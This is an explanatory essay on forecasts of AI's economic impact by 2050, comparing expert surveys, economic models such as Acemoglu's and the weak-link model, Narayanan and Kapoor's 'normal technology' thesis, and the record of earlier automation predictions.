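Research has moved further still, at least in mathematics. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a regular survey of AI specialists, found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. This happened in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

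None of this shows that a robot can empty a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a panel in 2030 could still find it hard to choose between scenarios. But a 38.6% chance of slow progress now looks too high.

Moving that probability to the other scenarios would change the economists' forecasts for 2050 little. If progress was moderate, they expected growth of 2.8% and a participation rate of 57%. The expert panel's answers to a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026 provide a partial test. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but forecast the same participation rate if rapid progress happened, 55%. Faster progress in AI would not persuade these economists that near-full automation is coming by 2050 unless they also changed their minds about what capable AI does to an economy.

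### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, had reached the opposite conclusion about why forecasts differ: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, a sceptic and an enthusiast would forecast similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of their spread. The researchers fitted one probability curve to each person's overall forecast and another to the same person's forecast for rapid progress. They used these curves and the probability the person gave to rapid progress to calculate the person's implied forecast for slow or moderate progress. They then pooled everyone's curves and divided the total variance into four parts.

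| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts for 2050 | Growth in output | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

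The figure in the last row is tiny, but it would be larger than the one in the second row if Cunningham were right about these economists. Most of the spread comes from each economist being very unsure what would follow even from a known level of AI, rather than from disagreement between them.

The last row is so small partly because the economists thought rapid progress would not affect growth very much. If rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, an economist who gives it a 28% chance instead of 14% will expect growth to be only 0.14 points higher. If it would add 20 points, the same difference in probability raises expected growth by 2.8 points, so disagreements about AI capability would lead to very different economic forecasts.

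The rapid scenario is also open-ended, so one person may picture AI that only just meets the description, while another pictures AI that passed it in 2028 and kept improving. The calculation would count the resulting gap between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. The researchers acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios similarly.

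Cunningham's claim may still hold for the wider debate, which includes people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The survey included few, if any, such people, though some of its AI experts held views closer to theirs than the medians suggest. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% a year or more by 2050 if progress was rapid.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The much-quoted date of 2047 for machines that can do every task comes from a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The researchers answered in October 2023, so the survey is now mainly a record of what the field thought a year after ChatGPT came out. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060, so the forecasts were already changing quickly.

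The gap between the survey's date for machines being able to do every task, 2047, and its date for automating every occupation, 2116, is puzzling. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task, no occupation would be left for people. Anyone who gave both dates would be contradicting themselves.

To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues put many questions to random subsets of the participants. The question about tasks had 1,714 respondents and the question about occupations had 774, so the two dates seem to come largely from different people. This removes the contradiction, but the difference is still puzzling because random groups of the same researchers should give similar answers to similar questions.

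The questions differed in two other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone in the other group who feared a war or a collapse had a reason to give a later date. Before giving a date for all jobs, the people asked about occupations also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

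Nobody has tested these explanations separately, but the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not a fluke of one sample. Answers to another question in the survey support the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and a simple projection from the median answer reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042.

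The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% two years after machines could do every task, and 60% after thirty years. By these estimates, machines could match people in 2047 and still not be far ahead of them in 2050.

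### The expert panel in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports more recent forecasts, which its expert panel gave in April and May. The panel was asked about AGI, defined as an AI on sale that could beat nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it did, was 2050.

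The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, but both figures assume that AGI arrives this century. There is a 20% chance that it does not, which lowers the overall chances to 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation combines medians that may come from different people.

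Even then, AGI of this kind might not be able to lay bricks, and firms would still have to adopt it. The median expert's forecast is therefore hard to reconcile with near-full automation by 2050, although the experts' 25% point, which is 2039 if AGI arrives this century, is early enough to allow it.

The same experts also forecast how historically important AI would be in 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks electricity as a technology of the century and agriculture as a technology of the millennium. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI would rank at least as high as electricity and a 35% chance that it would rank higher. Their average rating had risen slightly since the summer of 2025, and superforecasters' ratings had risen by about twice as much.

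### Models that date the automation of work

Models can show which assumption a forecast's date depends on, which is hard to learn from a survey. The best-known model that produces a date comes from the consulting firm McKinsey's report *A Future That Works* (2017). The report broke some 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers or operating a machine. For each activity, it estimated when technology would be good enough, how long developers would need to build it into a product, and when the product would cost less than a worker. It then assumed that use would spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

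Wages strongly affect the dates in a model like this. Suppose that AI can reconcile a company's accounts in 2027 and that developers have a finished product by 2030. The product is already cheaper than a clerk in Germany in 2030, but not in India until 2040. If most firms take 15 years to adopt it after that, the work will be largely automated in Germany by 2045 and in India by 2055. An earlier laboratory breakthrough would do little to change the Indian date, because firms there would still wait until the product was cheaper than a clerk.

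In the 2017 edition, McKinsey forecast that machines would take over half of the activities people then did for pay by about 2055, give or take 20 years. After ChatGPT, McKinsey revised its estimates of what technology could do, and *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023) moved the middle date to about 2045, with a range from 2030 to 2060. The later edition predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so an update would presumably give an even earlier date. Because these dates are for half of all activities, people could still be doing a large part of today's work in 2050 even if the 2045 forecast is right.

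### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how much productivity AI would add. The calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies three numbers:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saved on each

Acemoglu treated about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, as exposed to AI. Automation would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy. AI would cut labour costs in these tasks by about 27%, and because labour is a little over half of the total cost, the overall saving would be about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which would raise annual growth of 2% to 2.07%.

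The small estimate comes from multiplying fractions, each of which is open to challenge. The 20% rests on a 2023 assessment of what language models could do. The 23% comes from a study of whether firms would save money by using computer vision to replace people who inspect things by eye. The 27% comes from early experiments in which people still did the job, with help from AI assistants. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from similar estimates of exposure and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times as much, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

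Better AI would raise all three numbers, but the formula limits the gain. If AI did every task in the economy and labour cost nothing, the gain would equal labour's share of costs, or a bit over 50%. The formula is an approximation for small changes. It leaves out factories that build more factories and research that produces better AI, so it cannot produce an industrial explosion whatever numbers go into it. Acemoglu's result is therefore evidence about the next ten years if AI remains a tool for a limited set of office tasks, but it is little evidence about whether AI will remain so limited.

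### Penn Wharton's projection to 2055

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, extended the calculation in September 2025. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* doubled the exposed share to 40%. Much of the difference comes from how Arnon and Acemoglu interpreted one category in the 2023 assessment, which covers tasks that AI could do between 50% and 90% of. The assessment also scored this category 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, so he left the category out. Arnon used the original definition and counted these tasks as 70% exposed.

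Arnon initially keeps the share worth automating at 23%, so AI affects a little over 9% of the economy. Arnon then assumes that the affected share reaches about 15% over two decades and that the saving in labour costs rises from 25% to 40%. If labour accounts for 55% of costs, the eventual gain is 15% × 40% × 55%, or 3.3%.

An adoption term spreads this gain over time, based on the pattern of earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing. AI's projected contribution to yearly growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. The economy is 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would have been without AI, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075. If the economy grows 2.5% a year, an extra 3% means it reaches any given level of output about 14 months sooner.

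By 2050, firms in Arnon's projection have adopted AI for most of the tasks where it is profitable, and growth has almost returned to normal. But AI has affected only about 15% of the economy, so adoption is nearly complete without having transformed very much. Arnon leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation, which over 30 years could easily matter more than anything in the formula. Arnon also warns that better data or better AI could change the estimates significantly.

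### Three scenarios for 2030

A standard economic model can also produce enormous effects if its inputs are large enough. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses three sets of assumptions in one model of the American economy. The assumptions cover how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

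| Change | Output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and the economy is growing by 15% a year. Nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed. Wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other jobs are 34% higher. Wages in those other jobs rise because tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another. When AI makes contracts and reports cheap, people still need electricians and builders, and their work becomes more valuable.

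Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions, and they give no probabilities for them. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because the model does not include rapid progress in robotics. AI's effect on research is minor even in the extreme scenario, because physical laboratory work limits it. However, the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it probably understates this effect.

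They also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it. When they put the median answers into the model, economic output in 2030 was about 8% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The public's views on AI imply a bigger effect by 2030 than Arnon projects for 2055.

The results also give Cunningham's argument some support. The amount by which AI raises output in 2030 varies by a factor of 20 across the three scenarios, even though all three use the same economic theory. But the inputs include how quickly firms adopt AI as well as what it can do, and many of the surveyed economists disagreed about adoption.

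### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, economists from both sides of this debate signed a joint statement organised by Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, and called for research and new institutions to prepare.

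The announcement gives no year for the transformation and no probability that it will happen. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, came closest to giving a date by saying that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt but "AI may give us only a few years". Acemoglu also signed, but spoke of redirecting AI to benefit workers, which someone can support without believing that rapid change is likely.

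The statement is good evidence that leading economists take the possibility of a very large transformation seriously, but weak evidence about 2050, because people can agree on the need to prepare while giving very different odds. An economist who thought rapid progress had only a 14% chance could still sign it, since an unlikely event can be worth preparing for if its effects would be large.

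## The case that 2050 is too early

Some academics think the transformation will take much longer than most forecasters allow, for two largely independent reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organisations can only change so fast, however good AI becomes. The Stanford economist Charles Jones and several co-authors argue that even when machines do most tasks very cheaply, the remaining tasks will hold the economy back. Both arguments are about how soon firms will rebuild their work around AI and how much richer the economy will then be. Neither gives much reason to doubt that nearly all firms will use AI by 2050.

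### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a normal technology. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under their control, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. They do not mean that it is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan ranked AI with the Industrial Revolution.

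They divide the path from a research result to an economic effect into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion has two parts: early adoption, mostly by individuals, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change. Narayanan's World Bank slides give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | Speed limits |
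|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | AI can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

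The limit on invention is the least convincing of these. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades before building modern AI on them, and most now use a single design, the transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests that crowding is not slowing the field much now. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this limit, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow effects even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

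Innovation is slow when AI has to learn from mistakes that cost money or hurt people. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any person. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next version. The process took over two decades because each version had to be safe enough for the road. Even an AI that books travel can't learn by buying thousands of wrong tickets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable uses of AI to have more in common with driving than with chess.

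Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers cannot collect it from the internet, and privacy rules can stop them from using one hospital's records to improve a product for another. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may therefore have to go through its own trial and error. Benchmarks do not measure these obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practising law involves a lot that no exam tests, such as choosing a strategy when reasonable lawyers would disagree.

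Early adoption takes time even when a product is free, because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Reorganizing work around a new technology takes longer still. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired and trained people.

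### Why safety-critical work lags

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use statistical predictions to make decisions about people, such as who is likely to commit another crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers. In this kind of work, organisations were decades behind in adopting new methods.

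They think the main reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers do not foresee. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. The tool had done well in testing partly by flagging patients whose doctors had already diagnosed sepsis, when a warning was no longer useful.

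Regulators slow adoption further. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear, just as governments introduced new curbs on automated trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. So they are partly recommending slow diffusion in these fields, as well as predicting it. A country that rejected their advice might move faster, at least until something went wrong.

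### How many decades

The paper gives no date or probabilities, although its authors describe their view as a median outcome. "Decades" could mean 2045 or 2095. Electricity's effect on productivity became clear nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The same delay would end around 2062 if it began with ChatGPT in 2022, or around 2052 if it began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests. Either date would put reorganised work somewhat after 2050, but the comparison relies on one technology and the choice of starting date is subjective.

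Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines might one day do everything people do now, which would be near-full automation, but they think people would still have jobs. They expect that when machines take over a task, its price will fall and people will move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, some of which may not exist today. They think more and more jobs would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

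### An exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement has shifted a little. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit, but admitted they might be wrong, in which case they expected some sudden effects but still slower widespread diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they said their framework would hold even if AI improved itself. Many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a much more intelligent AI doctor would still need a hospital's permission to treat anyone.

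Narayanan stated the exception more plainly in a July 2026 talk, arguing that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

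Narayanan's exception for a discontinuity matters more than it would have a year earlier. The 2025 paper called AI's effect on real software engineering modest. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan told AI researchers that capabilities in software engineering and in their own field were advancing very rapidly. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, and such an AI could cause the discontinuity. Someone could therefore accept the whole framework for current AI and still expect a transformation well before 2050.

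On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project published its forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. One of their projects is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement using long, messy tasks such as open-ended research, which AI agents failed in the first tests.

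STABL's founders also want to remove some of the bottlenecks. They criticise people who point to a slow rule or process without asking whether it could be faster. They think people resist some changes for poor reasons, including self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and legal advice from AI. The possibility of removing bottlenecks weakens the case for a late date. If a delay comes from a rule that governments could change, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how long it will last.

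### Could AI install itself?

People had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors, but an AI agent can do some of the work of its own adoption. It can connect itself to a firm's old databases, write the training materials and test a new process on last year's orders. Jarred Sumner's 11-day code conversion was the kind of job that firms used to put off for years. If AI does much of the work of adopting AI, the delays will be shorter than they were for earlier technologies.

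In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra put a version of this objection to Narayanan, suggesting that AI might learn general skills in fields where data is easy to collect and then apply them elsewhere without much practice in each new job. Narayanan had already agreed that AI could learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers would not always have to write code for every one. But Narayanan said this learning will often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor are also extremely sceptical that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers that firms could use without careful testing and integration.

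Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different delays. Suppose an insurer needs four years to rebuild its claims process, with two and a half years of software work and training and a year and a half of negotiation with regulators and unions. If AI makes the software work and training ten times as fast, the project takes 1.75 years, but making them a hundred times as fast would save only about three more months.

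New firms can avoid much of this because they have no old process to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in a May 2026 essay that criminals who attack with AI do not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Nor do start-ups, at least in businesses that anyone can enter. The argument for slow adoption is therefore weakest in fields like software and strongest in medicine or banking, where a newcomer needs a licence.

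### Could anything prove the thesis wrong?

Another complaint is that the thesis is too vague to test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in 2025 that many readers would find it "almost tautological", and called it a very weak claim. Its core is that AI affects the world only when people deploy it, which gives them many chances to shape the result. Someone who expects robots to run most factories by 2040 could agree with that. The thesis also gives no dates, so its supporters could treat a decade of slow change as evidence for it, but attribute rapid change to a discontinuity.

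*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead, that AI's reliability lags behind its capability, and that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. But it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much AI will change. The objection has some merit, because a slow process can still end in a very large change.

The best reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor use the framework to make predictions that are easy to test, even though the framework itself may be hard to refute. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-stakes work, and they think it implausible that a large part of the economy will suddenly be automated. They would have been wrong if most hospitals let AI prescribe drugs without supervision by 2032, or if American productivity were growing by 8% a year.

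So far the economic evidence supports their view. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the paper but takes the opposing case seriously, points out that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable. But this does little to distinguish their view from its rivals, because most people who expect a transformation in the 2030s did not expect to see it in the employment figures of 2026.

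### Baumol's cost disease

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue briefly, in *AGI is not a milestone*, that AI will improve some parts of the economy much more than others, and that the weakest part will limit long-run growth. Economists have developed this argument in much more detail, and it does not depend on firms being slow to change.

The idea of Baumol's cost disease goes back to the economist William Baumol, who wrote about the performing arts in the 1960s. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did when Beethoven wrote it, while factory workers now make far more per hour. Concert halls still have to raise musicians' pay, or the musicians will leave for better-paid work. So concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists see the same effect in teaching, nursing and hairdressing.

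Imagine a village of 100 workers, each of whom can make ten chairs or give ten haircuts a day. The villagers always want equal numbers of both, so half the workers make chairs, and the village produces 500 chairs and 500 haircuts. Then a machine lets each chair-maker produce 100 chairs a day. About nine workers can now make all the chairs the village wants, and the other 91 cut hair. Production rises to about 909 of each.

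Productivity in chair-making has risen tenfold, but the village is only 82% better off. A haircut now costs as much as ten chairs, and the villagers spend 91% of their money on haircuts. If making chairs took no labor, all 100 workers could cut hair and the village would have 1,000 chairs and 1,000 haircuts, only twice what it had at the start.

Something similar happened to farming. In 1900, about four in ten American workers farmed, and now fewer than two in a hundred do. Farms became so productive that food is now a much smaller share of people's spending, so further improvements in farming no longer raise living standards much.

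Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines take over more tasks, the price of those tasks falls, and their share of total spending may fall too. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve, which Charles Jones calls weak links. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since argued that weak links would make growth accelerate slowly even as machines took over most tasks.

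### The weak-link model

The model uses a production function, which is a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. With n equally important tasks:

Y = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r) ÷ n]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output and each x is the amount of one task that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the price of one task falls to a quarter of what it was. People then use only twice as much of it relative to other tasks, so their relative spending on it halves. When σ is below one, tasks complement each other, so cheap contracts don't much help a builder who has no bricklayers.

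If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = n ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey made up of equal stretches. Each task corresponds to a stretch of road, and the number of workers on it corresponds to the speed. If you drive two equal stretches in an hour each, the journey takes two hours. Covering one of them instantly would cut the journey to one hour and double your average speed. That is the most you could gain from going faster on that stretch, because the other would still take an hour.

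Now take an economy with 100 tasks and one worker on each. Every x is 1, so output is 100 ÷ 100, or 1. Then AI makes 50 of the tasks free, in unlimited amounts. Their x becomes infinite and their 1/x becomes zero. What happens next depends on the 50 workers who used to do them:

- If they stay idle, the other 50 tasks still have one worker each, and output is 100 ÷ 50, or 2.
- If they move to the other tasks, each of those has two workers, so its 1/x is a half. Output is 100 ÷ 25, or 4.

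In general, if a share s of tasks becomes free, the sum in the formula's denominator shrinks to 1 − s times its old size. Output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s) if the freed workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks also gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². The table's yearly growth rates spread each gain over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050.

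| Share of tasks made free | Output if freed workers stay idle | Yearly growth | Output if they move | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 0.9% | 1.6 times | 1.9% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.9% | 4 times | 5.9% |
| 80% | 5 times | 6.9% | 25 times | 14.4% |
| 95% | 20 times | 13.3% | 400 times | 28.4% |

Rich countries usually grow by about 2% a year. If AI did half of all tasks for nothing by 2050, it would add about one and a half times that 2% to annual growth if the freed workers stayed idle, or about three times that 2% if they moved to other tasks. That is surprisingly little growth from a machine that can do so much, but it is not slow by most economists' standards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists' median forecast for growth around 2050 was 3.5% a year even if AI progress was rapid. The growth rates in the table include only the gains from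 automation. Other improvements would add to them, but adding the usual 2% or so would count some gains twice, because some of that growth has always come from automation.

The model also shows why better AI might make little difference. If AI made half the tasks ten times as productive and no workers moved, output would rise by a factor of 1.82. Making those tasks a hundred times as productive would raise the factor to 1.98, and no improvement in them could raise it above 2. Once AI is very productive at a task, getting better at it adds little output, so further gains have to come from tasks that AI cannot yet do.

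If machines do a share s of tasks, human hours per unit of output fall to (1 − s)² of their old level, whether or not the freed workers move. Hours per unit drop below 5% of the old level, the cut-off for near-full automation, when machines do about 78% of tasks. An economy could therefore meet that cut-off while people still did more than a fifth of today's tasks and everyone had a full-time job.

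Real gains would be smaller than these, because AI needs chips, electricity and often robots, which all cost money. The model also assumes that an accountant who loses their job can immediately become as good a nurse as anyone else, and that twice as many nurses can do twice as much nursing.

### How strongly tasks depend on each other

Much depends on the choice of 0.5 for the elasticity. The next table keeps half the tasks free and changes only σ.

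| Elasticity of substitution | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 1,024 times |

With an elasticity of zero, people need tasks in fixed proportions, like the chairs and haircuts in the village. At one or above, output has no ceiling, and making a single task free would make it infinite. That is absurd, which is a good reason to think the true elasticity is below one. But raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the forecast from a prosperous few decades to an economy that nobody would recognise, and past data cannot settle the figure for tasks that AI has not yet changed.

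The elasticity is also likely to be higher over decades than over months, because firms find ways to do without a scarce task. When cashiers became expensive, supermarkets let customers scan their own shopping rather than building robot cashiers. A task that looks essential in 2026 may be essential only to the way firms work then, and this supports forecasts of fast change.

In reply to the weak-link argument, Damon Binder argued that production could grow twentyfold if people still had to do one task in 20. This model gives the same result when workers can move and the elasticity is zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, production could grow 400-fold. So someone can believe in both weak links and an industrial explosion. The two camps disagree mostly about how many essential tasks will still need people.

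### When no essential task is left

The model has a ceiling only while people still do something essential. As s approaches 100%, 1/(1 − s)² grows without limit. Suppose machines take over two more tasks in every hundred each year, and the freed workers move to the rest. Output grows by 4% in the first year, by 8.5% in the year machines go from 50 tasks to 52, and by 23% in the year they go from 80 to 82. Growth speeds up even though the pace of automation is constant, because the workers freed from each task are spread over fewer remaining tasks.

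The weak-link argument is therefore a reason to expect most of the growth to come late, but it does not rule out explosive growth. If machines can eventually do every essential task, human labour will no longer limit growth, which will then depend on things like energy, raw materials and the time it takes to build factories.

### Work that stays human by law or choice

Some tasks might stay with people even if machines could do them better. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher. Whether AI can replace one depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not and will not allow. They see similar obstacles in almost every job.

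That probably overstates how much work the law protects, because laws often require a person only to approve work, not to do all of it. A doctor who signs 200 AI-written treatment plans a day satisfies the rule while doing a small part of what doctors used to do. But the part still left to people can limit the whole process. If AI can prepare a lawsuit in minutes but a judge must still hear every case, the number of judges limits how many cases the courts can finish.

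Laws can also change when machines become clearly safer than people. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's self-driving cars have had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. The figures are Waymo's own, but studies in scientific journals have reached similar conclusions. With results like these, safety becomes a reason to replace human drivers. The essay warns that people may still not feel safe in self-driving cars, so a rule requiring a human driver could remain in force after safety no longer justifies it.

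Customers may also prefer a person simply because it is a person. Computers have been better at chess than any human for about twenty years, and fans still follow the human champion. The same preference might protect human work in live music, sport, religious services, psychotherapy and some care for small children. Baumol's cost disease suggests that machine-made goods would then become very cheap, human services would become expensive by comparison, and people would spend most of their money on those services. Economic growth could look modest even if factories were making a hundred times as much, because growth statistics give little weight to goods that people spend little on.

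A preference for human services would not necessarily slow down other work. A violinist who takes 30 minutes to play a quartet does not delay a car factory, but a law requiring a human to inspect every car would.

Such tastes might not survive a large difference in price. Cinemas employed thousands of musicians to accompany silent films, and dismissed most of them within a few years after recorded sound arrived. Some of the audience may well have preferred the orchestra, but not enough to pay for it. Demand for human work seems safest where people would not count a machine's version as the same thing, as with a football match.

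If customers and laws reserved even a tenth of today's paid work for people, machines would never do nearly all of it, however capable they became. Far more than a tenth of workers are in teaching, health care, child care and hospitality. But nurses also spend time on records and supplies, and few patients would insist that a person do that work.

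## How earlier forecasts of automation and AI turned out

People have been predicting dates for advances in automation and AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to give some idea of how far to trust forecasts about 2050. Some forecasters were wrong about what machines would be able to do, while others were wrong about whether people would use them or what would happen to jobs.

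### Chess, theorems and "any work"

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four forecasts for the next ten years. One was that a computer would become world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", according to AGIRecord, a website that lists failed predictions about AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the forecast. The University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History* explains that early researchers had badly underestimated the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it on a computer. Deep Blue mostly avoided this problem by searching about 200 million positions a second.

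Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by 1968. Whether and when that happened depends on the meaning of "important" and "discover". In 1976, two mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the proof themselves. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, without human help, though few people outside the field had heard of it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs step by step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The hypothesis is important by any standard, but Bernhard Riemann had stated it in 1859, so a strict judge could still say that no computer had discovered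 it. Depending on the standard used, the forecast came true 8, 28 or 58 years late, or has yet to come true.

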